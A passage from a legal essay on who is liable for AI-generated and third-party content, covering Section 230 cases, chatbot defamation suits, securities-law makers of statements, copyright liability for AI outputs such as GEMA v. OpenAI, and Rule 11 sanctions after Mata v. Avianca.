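Section 230 protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them. One of the leading cases involved Ton Cremers, head of security at the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, who ran an email newsletter about stolen art in his spare time. Robert Smith, a handyman, emailed him about Ellen Batzel, a lawyer he had worked for. Smith wrote that Batzel had boasted of descending from a senior Nazi and that he believed the old paintings on her walls were looted. Cremers changed a few words and sent the email to his list, whose readers included hundreds of museum officials, insurance investigators and police. Batzel denied Smith's story and said she lost several prominent clients.

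In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit was inclined to agree that Batzel would probably have won if not for Section 230. But Marsha Berzon, writing for the majority, held that choosing the email and lightly editing it did not make Cremers its developer. She reasoned that immunity for publishers would cover very little if it did not cover their usual freedom "to choose among proffered material".

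Judge Ronald Gould disagreed. According to a summary of his later opinion in the case by Stanford CIS (2003), a law school centre, he thought Congress meant to protect people who screen out bad material, not people who select material for publication without checking whether it is true. Berzon answered that selecting and screening out are inseparable. Her logic is right, since someone who includes ten emails out of a hundred has excluded ninety. But readers may reasonably give more weight to ten emails that an editor picked than to a forum from which a moderator deleted ten posts.

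Cremers did not win outright, because Smith said he would never have sent the email if he had known where it would go. The court held that Section 230 protects a publisher only if a reasonable person in the same position would conclude that the writer had provided the material for publication online, and it sent the case back to decide whether Smith's email met that test. Berzon explained that a website owner who receives a defamatory letter in the post from an old friend and puts it online gets no protection.

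### The cheerleader and the gossip site

Nik Richie's website, TheDirty.com, published anonymous gossip, mostly about private people. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment Recordings LLC* (2014), users submitted thousands of posts a day, and Richie or his staff chose 150 to 200 to publish. They deleted nudity, threats and racial slurs but did not check facts, and Richie usually added a one-line joke signed "-nik".

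In late 2009 the site published posts about Sarah Jones, a Kentucky schoolteacher and a cheerleader for the Cincinnati Bengals football team. One said she had slept with every player on the team, and another said she surely had two sexually transmitted infections. Under the second post, Richie added a crude remark about teachers. Jones sent him more than 27 emails asking him to remove the posts, but he did so only after she sued.

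The trial judge ruled that Section 230 did not protect Richie. He held that a site owner who encourages unlawful posts and then adds comments "ratifying or adopting" them becomes their creator or developer. The jury awarded Jones $338,000, including $300,000 in punitive damages. *"Dirty" Verdict Sets Up Section 230 Appeal* (Robinson, 2013) quotes the site's lawyer as saying that no other website owner had lost such a case over an unrelated person's post since 1996.

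The appeals court threw out the verdict. Julia Smith Gibbons, writing for the court, adopted the material-contribution test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Under this test, a website develops unlawful content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. An editor who corrects the spelling of a libellous message keeps the immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" from "[Name] did not steal the artwork" loses it.

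Roommates.com lost part of its immunity because it required users to state their sex and sexual orientation, then hid housing listings based on their answers. In another case, a company called Accusearch lost its immunity because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records. Richie, by contrast, neither required libels nor paid for them, and his submission form only asked people to say what was happening.

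Gibbons also rejected liability by adoption, writing that it "abuses the concept of responsibility" because nobody can make another person's statement defamatory by commenting on it afterwards. Jason Allen's argument for copyright in a picture he accepted from Midjourney relies on a similar idea of adoption. (Ratification in agency law, by which a person who accepts an act done on their behalf is bound by it, is a separate doctrine.)

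Gibbons's argument works for the joke, which made the accusations no more defamatory than they already were. It does less to excuse Richie's choice of posts, which put them in front of the readers of a site with about 600,000 visits a day. Under the common law, that choice would have made him a publisher. Gibbons did not deny this, and wrote that Section 230 "subverts common-law publisher-liability". *Dirty World* is therefore poor authority for the idea that choosing what to publish is blameless. It shows only that Congress decided to excuse that choice online and leave victims to pursue the people who wrote the posts. Jones conceded that she had never tried to identify them.

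### When choosing is the chooser's own speech

Ten years later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms could moderate posts. The Court said that a platform that compiles and ranks other people's posts by its own standards creates its own expressive product, which the First Amendment protects. That view is hard to reconcile with treating a website as a mere host. The Court did not decide whether feeds that respond only to what users do online are also protected expression.

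This protection soon led a court to deny TikTok immunity for a recommendation. TikTok's "For You" feed had recommended to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video that encouraged viewers to choke themselves, and she died after trying it. Her mother sued. Patty Shwartz, writing for the Third Circuit, reasoned that if curating a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. The recommendation was therefore not information "provided by another", and Section 230 did not protect TikTok from liability for it. The mother still had to prove her claims before TikTok could be held liable.

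Shwartz limited the ruling to recommendations that don't depend on a specific request, and said a video the girl had found by searching might be treated differently. She also acknowledged a possible conflict with *Dirty World*.

Reactions to her reasoning were mixed, even among people who liked the result. *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the opinion. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, supports the outcome but not the reasoning. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* treats the case as an example of how *Moody*'s logic can "boomerang" on platforms that want free-speech protection without liability.

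The inference does seem too quick, because choosing pieces doesn't make anyone their author, as with the sea shanties. TikTok's own message was roughly "you will like this", and the video was still somebody else's. That message may be enough to support the claim by Anderson's mother, who complained that TikTok had recommended a dangerous video to a child. It would support Sarah Jones's claim much less, because she complained about what the posts said.

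Matey would have reached a similar result without relying on the First Amendment. He read Section 230 as protecting TikTok from liability for hosting the video, but not for continuing to distribute it when, according to the complaint, the company knew that children had died.

In March 2026, a California judge, Richard Seeborg, dismissed a claim in *Suddeth v. Meta* that Meta's algorithms had helped spread fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. He dismissed it because the scammers alone had written the advertisements. On the same day, in *Bouck v. Meta*, he refused to dismiss a similar claim alleging that Meta's AI had written parts of the advertisements.

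### Who wrote the chatbot's sentence?

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes both decisions. In *Bouck*, an advertiser could type a message promising enormous returns, and Meta's tool would produce a range of advertisements with new wording, pictures and videos. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced this language without the scammers' "inspiration", but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

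Meta also argued that it hadn't known the advertisements were suspicious, because software had reviewed them. Seeborg was not persuaded, because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that the judge never properly explained when a company counts as knowing what its software has reviewed. The criticism is fair, and many firms will face the same question if they let AI approve what they publish.

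The investors' success ended in June 2026, when Seeborg dismissed their case. He reasoned that a federal statute barred people from suing in this way under state law if Meta's own false statements had led them to buy shares. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar cases in July.

The law professor Eugene Volokh makes the general case against immunity for chatbots in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. He argues that an AI company that produces a false accusation from text containing no such accusation has surely contributed to what makes the accusation unlawful. Others, including Jess Miers in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), take the opposite view. One argument for immunity is that a model's words derive from what other people have written. Volokh replies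 that a person who copies each word of a libel from a different web page has still written the libel.

Volokh's argument is stronger. If Section 230 protected the AI company, the victim might have nobody to sue, whereas Jones could at least have looked for the people who wrote the posts. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks the law is no defence for content that ChatGPT creates, as Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* notes. Volokh accepts that an AI company may be immune when its system accurately summarises what somebody else wrote.

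Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) suggests that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company asks them to dismiss a case at the start.

### The journalist who checked

*Walters v. OpenAI* appears to be the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the output described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the case, of fraud and embezzlement. The journalist checked the complaint, recognised the error and did not publish the accusation, according to a commentary on the decision, also titled *Walters v. OpenAI*.

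Walters sued OpenAI, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled against him. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that one reason was that a reasonable reader who knew, as the journalist did, that ChatGPT might make things up would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters failed to show that the journalist had believed it.

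Defamation law has always covered personal letters, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* points out, so Walters did not lose merely because only one person saw the accusation. But if the journalist had printed the summary as news, the argument that helped OpenAI would not have helped him, because his readers would have had no reason to discount the summary as a chatbot's invention.

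People also believe AI text when nobody has warned them about it or when they didn't set out to use a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 after customers cancelled contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had seen a claim in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The government had never sued it. If the company can prove its customers' accounts, it can show that people believed the false claim and that this caused damage, which Walters couldn't show.

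Google has failed to end two other American cases early. In July 2026 it lost its bid to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September another judge let part of James Keene's case proceed. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says an AI Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence. He alleges that the Wikipedia article did not contain that claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). If he is right, Google can hardly argue that it was passing on information from Wikipedia.

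A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026 and held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked companies to fraud. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains that the overview had combined material from several sources into an answer with a structure found in none of them. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this and called the overview "a self-contained statement", as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal.

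The Georgia and Munich courts disagree less than they seem to, because the journalist in the Georgia case was testing a tool he knew to be unreliable, while the Munich judges found nothing in the overview to suggest it was unreliable.

### A user who posts the accusation

In all these cases, the plaintiff blamed the company behind the AI. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists false statements republished to millions among the harder problems still before the courts. The user's liability is uncertain, but the older cases suggest how a court might approach it.

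Suppose a blogger asks a chatbot to summarise a planning dispute, and the summary includes a false claim that a local builder bribed an inspector. The blogger posts it without opening the planning file. Under the common law, the blogger has published a libel, and the failure to check is good evidence of negligence.

Section 230 might still protect the blogger. Volokh notes that courts have protected people who copy text from the internet into their own posts. The statute requires a content provider to be a "person or entity", and although a chatbot is neither, the company that runs it qualifies. If that company created the accusation, the blogger can claim to have done no more than Cremers did. Any argument by the builder that the company wrote the libel therefore also supports the blogger's defense.

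The statute covers anyone responsible for creating a statement even "in part", so the user and the company may both count as creators. Much would depend on the prompt. A user who asks for a post exposing the builder as a crook has requested what makes the post defamatory, but one who asks for a neutral summary has not, and probably would not count as a creator under the material-contribution test.

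Under *Batzel*, the blogger would also have to show that it was reasonable to think the company had provided the answer for publication online. AI companies know that people post what chatbots write, but they give each answer to one user, for whatever purpose that user has. If the blogger instead distributes the summary in a printed leaflet, Section 230 almost certainly won't apply, even though the words and the carelessness are the same.

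The problem is harder if the blogger runs the request ten times and posts the one summary that says the builder bribed someone, when the other nine say he did not. For readers, the effect is the same as if the blogger had deleted "not" from an accurate summary, which would forfeit immunity under *Roommates.com*. But the blogger only selected a summary, and *Batzel* and *Dirty World* protect selection. A court might well side with the builder, because Richie chose among accusations that other people had sent him, whereas the blogger kept asking until an accusation appeared. If Section 230 doesn't apply, the nine rejected summaries would be damaging evidence, because they gave the blogger good reason to doubt the one that was posted.

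The blogger can't easily claim copyright in the summary while also relying on Section 230, because that defence requires somebody else to have created the wording.

### Making a statement to investors

American securities law has its own test for whose statement something is. Rule 10b-5, a federal regulation, forbids people to "make" untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), shareholders claimed that an investment adviser had helped write misleading prospectuses for a group of mutual funds. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the adviser had not made the statements, because the funds were legally separate and had issued the prospectuses themselves. The Court defined the maker of a statement as whoever has ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether and how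 to communicate it.

Justice Clarence Thomas compared the adviser to a speechwriter. The person who delivers the speech, he wrote, "takes credit—or blame—for what is ultimately said".

If a finance director has a chatbot write an earnings announcement and then approves it for release, a court would probably treat the director as having made the statement, because the director has ultimate authority over it. The director would still not be liable for an honest mistake, because Rule 10b-5 requires an intent to deceive or, in most courts, at least recklessness. Releasing figures without reading them might count as reckless.

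*Janus* seemed to leave a gap for people who knowingly pass on someone else's lie, and the Court largely closed it in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo, who worked at a brokerage firm, emailed two potential investors that a company had $10 million in "confirmed assets", though he knew its assets were worth less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the text, and Lorenzo pasted it into emails sent under his own name. The lower court had held that he was not the maker of the statements, but the Supreme Court held that he had violated other parts of the rule, which forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, by sending statements he knew were false, intending to defraud.

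An employee who pastes a chatbot's invented sales figures into an email to investors would be in much the same position as Lorenzo if they knew the figures were false and meant to deceive. If they believed the figures, *Lorenzo* would not apply. Knowledge matters little under Section 230, and Richie kept his immunity even though Jones had sent him more than 27 emails.

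## GEMA v. OpenAI: who is liable when an output copies a protected work

Section 230 does not apply to copyright claims, and an honest mistake is less of a defense in copyright than in defamation. In 1976 a federal court decided that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" was the same song as "He's So Fine" with different words. As the copyright lawyer Robert Clarida recalls in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"* (2025), the judge held Harrison liable even though he did not think Harrison had copied the song deliberately.

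An AI user can infringe in much the same way. Suppose the café owner's lighthouse image closely matches a living printmaker's woodcut, which the owner has never seen. O'Connor's two poets each owned their poem because neither had copied the other. The café owner can't rely on that if the model learned the woodcut during training, because the image then derives from the woodcut even if the owner didn't know it. When the owner prints the image on 200 menus, the owner makes 200 infringing copies.

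It is harder to say who made the first copy, which appeared on the owner's screen. The answer matters because whoever makes a copy is strictly liable as a direct infringer. Anyone else can be liable only for their part in that infringement, and American law has recently made this kind of liability much harder to prove.

### The person who presses the button

American courts look for volitional conduct, the act that makes someone the direct maker of a copy rather than just the owner of the machine that made it. The idea comes from *Netcom* (1995), where a California court refused to hold an internet company directly liable for copies its system made automatically when a customer posted something. The judge required "some element of volition or causation", and lawyers have argued ever since about whether volition and causation are the same thing.

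The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008). The cable company Cablevision planned to let customers record programmes on hard disks at its premises instead of on a box at home. Judge John Walker considered whether the volitional act was Cablevision's design and maintenance of the system or the customer's order to copy a specific programme. He held that the customer made the copy, as the user of a video recorder does, because the customer is "the person who actually presses the button".

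Walker argued that a copy shop makes the copies when its staff turn a professor's readings into course packs, but not when customers operate the photocopier themselves. He reasoned that an employee chooses to carry out a request, while a machine responds to commands automatically.

A photocopier customer supplies the page, and Cablevision's customer picked the programme, but someone who asks an image generator for a plumber from a video game and gets Nintendo's Mario did not pick Mario. An AI system looks more like the photocopier, which suggests that the user makes the copy, but this difference weakens the comparison. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a 2014 dissent that these disputes usually come down to "who selects the copyrighted content". In the Mario example, neither party did, because the provider selected the training data and the user asked for a plumber.

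Walker also mentioned video on demand, where the cable company chooses the individual films and has them ready before anyone asks. He thought this gave the company far more control than Cablevision had over its customers' recordings. A model that has memorised a song is in some ways closer to video on demand, because the song is in the provider's system before the user asks for it. The comparison is imperfect because providers don't usually train models to memorise songs for users to request.

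### Zillow's moderators

A company can directly infringe copyright by selecting material that other people supplied. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a photography studio sued the property website Zillow for using its pictures of houses. The Ninth Circuit said the studio could show volitional conduct, which direct infringement requires, by proving that Zillow exercised control beyond the general running of its website, selected material for upload, download, transmission or storage, or instigated the copying.

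Zillow's ordinary listings included 54,257 of the studio's photos, which stayed up after the houses sold. Zillow was not a direct infringer here, because estate agents and other outside sources had chosen and uploaded every photo and had vouched for Zillow's right to use it. Zillow was directly liable for 3,921 photos in Digs, a section for people planning home improvements, because its moderators had picked them and tagged them so that visitors could search by things like room and style. It was not liable for 2,093 others that users had saved to their own boards, where the photos might have come up for a moderator's review. The court wrote that for those photos, "the only display that occurred was triggered by the user".

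In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), by contrast, employees of another property website looked at each photo a user submitted and clicked a button to accept it. The Fourth Circuit held that the website was not a direct infringer, partly because this screening reduced the amount of infringing material. LoopNet's staff checked whether photos were acceptable, while Zillow's moderators decided which ones visitors could find. Judge Gould drew a similar distinction in *Batzel* between screening out bad posts and selecting posts for publication.

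When an advertising agency's employee chooses one of forty AI pictures for a client's website, the agency is in much the same position as Zillow. If the picture infringes copyright, the agency will find it hard to argue that the computer chose it.

The Second Circuit has given selection less weight. William Sagan bought a collection of bootleg concert films, personally chose which to sell online, and told his chief technology officer to post them. In *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022), the court held that Sagan was not directly liable because there was no evidence that he had pressed the button himself. Clarida thinks the court turned a useful comparison into a bad rule, and he seems right. A manager who picks an infringing AI picture shouldn't escape direct liability by having an assistant click "publish". The First Circuit had earlier held an archbishop directly liable after a colleague posted infringing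 texts on his instructions.

Clarida would treat "volition" as another word for proximate cause, the kind of cause that makes someone legally responsible for a harm. Judge Jon Newman took this view in 2019, and so does the Ninth Circuit. Walker disagreed with Newman and wrote that volition and causation are different. If they are the same, more than one person can be directly liable for a single copy, as two careless drivers can be for one crash. The studio in the Zillow case appealed to the Supreme Court, which could have settled what the test means but declined in October 2019 to hear the appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *VHT Inc. v. Zillow Group Inc.*

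### Nine German songs

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled directly on who is liable when an AI output copies a protected work. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song about a bakery. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT what the words of a song were, who had written it and how the chorus went, then asked for the first and second verses. ChatGPT answered with altered versions of the lyrics.

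The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, stored as numerical parameters, and that the models' answers also infringed copyright. German law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, but the court applied this exception only to assembling the training data, not to training the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

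OpenAI argued that the users were responsible, because ChatGPT produces no lyrics until somebody asks for them. The court answered that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible", according to Euronews (2025). According to the court's press release, reproduced in English in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reached this conclusion because OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics and was responsible for their architecture and for what they had memorised. The court also reasoned that the prompts were simple and that the models generated the specific content of the answers.

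The court was looking for *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. According to a headnote to the judgment, control can pass to a user who provokes an infringing output, but not through simple prompts like those in this case.

The case is closer than the press release suggests. GEMA's lawyers named each song, much as Cablevision's customers named a programme, so an American judge who followed Walker might say that the lawyers made the copies. For some of the tests, they also used custom versions of ChatGPT whose instructions described it as an expert able to reproduce lyrics correctly and completely. Still, a person who asks for the words of "Männer" supplies only the title, and the model produces every line of the answer. OpenAI's model also contained the song already, whereas Cablevision had nothing to record until a channel broadcast the programme.

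The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose its revenue from the lyrics, and to pay damages. If OpenAI does not stop, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

### Trying one song 176 times

The same court faced much more elaborate prompting in GEMA's case against Suno, whose AI system generates songs. This time GEMA sued over the music rather than the lyrics. GEMA's staff and lawyers pasted in the full original lyrics of each song and added the title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm.

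According to the judgment by LG München I (2026), GEMA also entered identical prompts many times: 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 4 for "Mambo No. 5". Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so the prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" alone would have produced 352. From the results, GEMA chose the recording that showed the infringement most clearly. Despite this selection, the court held Suno liable for the outputs on 31 July 2026.

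Choosing the worst of 352 recordings doesn't reliably show how often Suno copies a tune, though GEMA said that the other prompts had produced infringing recordings too. Liability doesn't require a high rate, since a single copy can infringe. Who supplied the copied part matters more. GEMA's staff supplied the words, which GEMA argued fixed nothing about the tune except which syllables to stress. The tune came from Suno's model, which had trained on the songs. If the staff had sung the melody into a microphone and asked for a cleaner version, Suno would have had a much better argument that the user was responsible.

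### What the American parties say

Plaintiffs in the United States tend to accuse the provider of making the copies and add a second theory as a fallback. Disney and Universal did this when they sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. Their complaint called the service a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies and claimed that Midjourney infringed directly. It also claimed secondary infringement, which would matter if the court decided that subscribers make the pictures. The vending machine comparison is apt in that the customer presses the button but the owner decides what goes inside. It is less apt when a subscriber types a prompt that no one at Midjourney foresaw.

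*The New York Times* also hedged when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, claiming contributory infringement in case users turned out to be the direct infringers. That lawsuit is now part of a large group of cases before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss a claim by authors that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. Smith reports in *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* that Stein gave two outputs based on George R.R. Martin's work as examples. OpenAI had argued that the authors hadn't shown enough similarity between the outputs and their books, so Stein didn't rule on who made the copies.

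In September 2026 both sides in the news publishers' cases asked Stein to rule without a trial. The publishers say the defendants copied their articles at five stages, one of which is output. For now they are pressing the claim about outputs against Microsoft only, because the court has yet to decide a request for sanctions against OpenAI. In its brief, as PPC Land describes it, OpenAI stresses that copying is rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim passages in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have, and got part of the text of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

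These figures may help OpenAI with fair use, the American defence that permits some unlicensed copying. They are less useful for deciding who made the 24 copies. At the same rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 such passages, and somebody would have made each one. The figures for deliberate extraction are more relevant to that question, because a person who sends thousands of prompts to force the model to reproduce an article resembles the user in the Munich headnote, who provokes the output and so takes control of it.

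### The Supreme Court narrows contributory liability

When *Cartoon Network* made it harder to sue companies directly, Walker reassured copyright owners that contributory liability "stands ready to provide adequate protection", but they can now rely on that reassurance much less.

On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for the internet provider Cox in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Music companies had sued Cox because it kept serving subscribers it knew were pirating songs. Writing for the Court, Thomas held that a company isn't liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe (quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Contributory infringement requires intent, and a plaintiff can show intent only by proving that the company induced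 the infringement or provided a service tailored to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other forms of secondary liability open, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers.

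Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* notes that the Supreme Court's decision may affect generative AI. The effect could be large if users are the ones who make the infringing copies. A general chatbot has many lawful uses, so it is hardly tailored to infringement, and its provider can know that some users extract song lyrics without intending that they do so. An image company that advertised its service with pictures of famous cartoon characters would be at greater risk of liability, because that looks like inducement.

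*Cox* helps a provider only if somebody else made the copy. Cox carried files that its subscribers had chosen, while an AI company's own system produces the picture or verse. Copyright owners therefore have good reason to argue that providers infringe directly, as GEMA did in Munich, and judges who think *Cox* gives owners too little protection may be more willing to agree. Owners can also still claim vicarious liability, which in copyright applies to a company that profits from infringement and could have stopped it, whatever the company intended. An AI provider that charges subscribers and can filter its outputs may fit that description better than Cox did.

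### Too weak for an author, strong enough for an infringer?

The U.S. Copyright Office says that prompts alone are not enough to make a user an author, so it may seem odd that they could make the same user an infringer.

The best argument that a person can consistently be held liable for an output without being its author is that authorship requires originating some expression, while infringement involves repeating someone else's. A customer who photocopies a chapter of a novel is not its author but has still made an infringing copy. The same is true, at least for the tune, of a songwriter who unconsciously repeats another composer's, as a court found George Harrison had done. A rule that excused everyone who contributed nothing original would excuse people who only copy.

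The best argument on the other side starts from the Office's reasons for refusing users credit. The Office says that users add too little, but also that the system, not the user, determines what the picture looks like. A photocopier customer, by contrast, determines all of that by choosing the page. Suppose someone asks for a cat reading a newspaper and gets a close copy of a cartoonist's cat. If the system determined the cat's face for the purposes of the user's copyright claim, the same is true when the cartoonist seeks damages.

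Each argument is right about some prompts. A user who asks for a famous cartoon cat by name, or pastes in a page of a novel and asks for it back, has chosen which work to copy. That user can fairly be considered an infringer without being an author. The second argument seems stronger when the user asked only for a cat, because that user has not chosen to copy anything. Strict liability doesn't defeat this argument because, as Clarida points out, the claimant still has to show that the defendant caused the harm.

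The two Munich courts were deciding different questions, but both considered whether the prompts had shaped the output. Finding that they hadn't, one court denied the man copyright in his logos and the other held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics, which had been produced with simple prompts. An American court could reach the opposite result on infringement if it asked only who initiated the copying.

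The worst outcome would be for both defences to succeed. The user says that the system chose the cartoon cat, the provider says that the user pressed the button, and nobody can sue the system because it isn't a person. Clarida worries that this would leave infringement with no direct infringers. He would borrow from the law on wild animals, under which the keeper of an escaped tiger is liable for the harm it does, regardless of the animal's intent. That points mainly to the provider, though on his view of causation a user who asked for the cat by name could be liable too.

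None of this would help the café owner with the menus. Whoever made the lighthouse image, the owner decided to print it, and a printed copy infringes even if the prompt had nothing to do with the woodcut. A reverse image search before printing would take a minute or two and make infringement less likely, but if it missed the woodcut, the search would be no defence.

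## Mata v. Avianca: signing for court filings, papers, patents and code made with AI

Checking an AI output is no defence to copyright infringement, but lawyers in American federal courts have a duty to check. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. The rule applies whoever wrote the paper. Partners have always signed briefs that juniors drafted, and in 2023 a New York judge applied the same rule to a brief whose cases came from ChatGPT.

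### Six opinions nobody had written

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine".

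The lawyer first asked the chatbot to argue his side of the question, then asked it for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases". Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that the chatbot "complied by making them up". Six of the opinions did not exist. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". The opinion starts as a widow's claim over her husband's death and turns into a claim by a different man who lost his seat on an overbooked flight.

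Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for grammar and "flow" but hadn't looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of them. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the opinions, Schwartz put together the excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca signed an affidavit attaching them. To get more time for Schwartz, who was on vacation, LoDuca also falsely told the court that he himself was away on vacation.

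Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, without a motion from Avianca, so the lawyers had never had the usual 21 days to withdraw the brief. In his court, that meant he had to find bad faith and not just carelessness. He found bad faith in both LoDuca and Schwartz. He wrote that an inadequate inquiry might have been merely unreasonable, but LoDuca had made none. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet.

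The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel didn't order them to apologise because he considered a compelled apology insincere.

The penalty was for signing without checking and for the weeks of evasion that followed, not for using ChatGPT. Castel saw nothing improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the two men had owned up in March or April. Besides the person who signed, Rule 11 covers any lawyer who "is responsible for the violation", which included Schwartz, who wrote the brief but could not sign it.

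### Two thousand cases later

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. By late November 2026 he had found 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to that point. With a few exceptions, his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material.

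Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered. He is probably right about the tools, but a count of court decisions lags behind what lawyers are doing, since a judge may take half a year to deal with a bad brief.

Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Rule 11 applies to them too. What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, so a judge can expect less of someone who has never used a law library, but checking whether a case exists takes no legal training.

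If models keep improving, a lawyer might argue that checking every citation is no longer reasonable. Learned Hand's inequality gives a rough answer. Suppose that only one AI citation in a thousand is fake and that a brief contains twenty. The chance of at least one fake is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

If a fake citation costs everyone involved $20,000 in wasted work, the expected loss is about $400. For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, looking up twenty citations at a minute each costs $100. On these invented figures, skipping the check is still careless, and it would remain so until the error rate fell to about a quarter of its assumed level. A court would probably apply a stricter standard, because several have read Rule 11 as requiring lawyers to read the cases they rely on, however unlikely a fake is.

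### Whose name is on the motion

Briefs often carry several lawyers' names, and in two recent rulings courts decided what duties each of those lawyers had. The first ruling, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), came from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued the former head of Alabama's prison system, whose lawyers at Butler Snow filed two motions containing five false citations.

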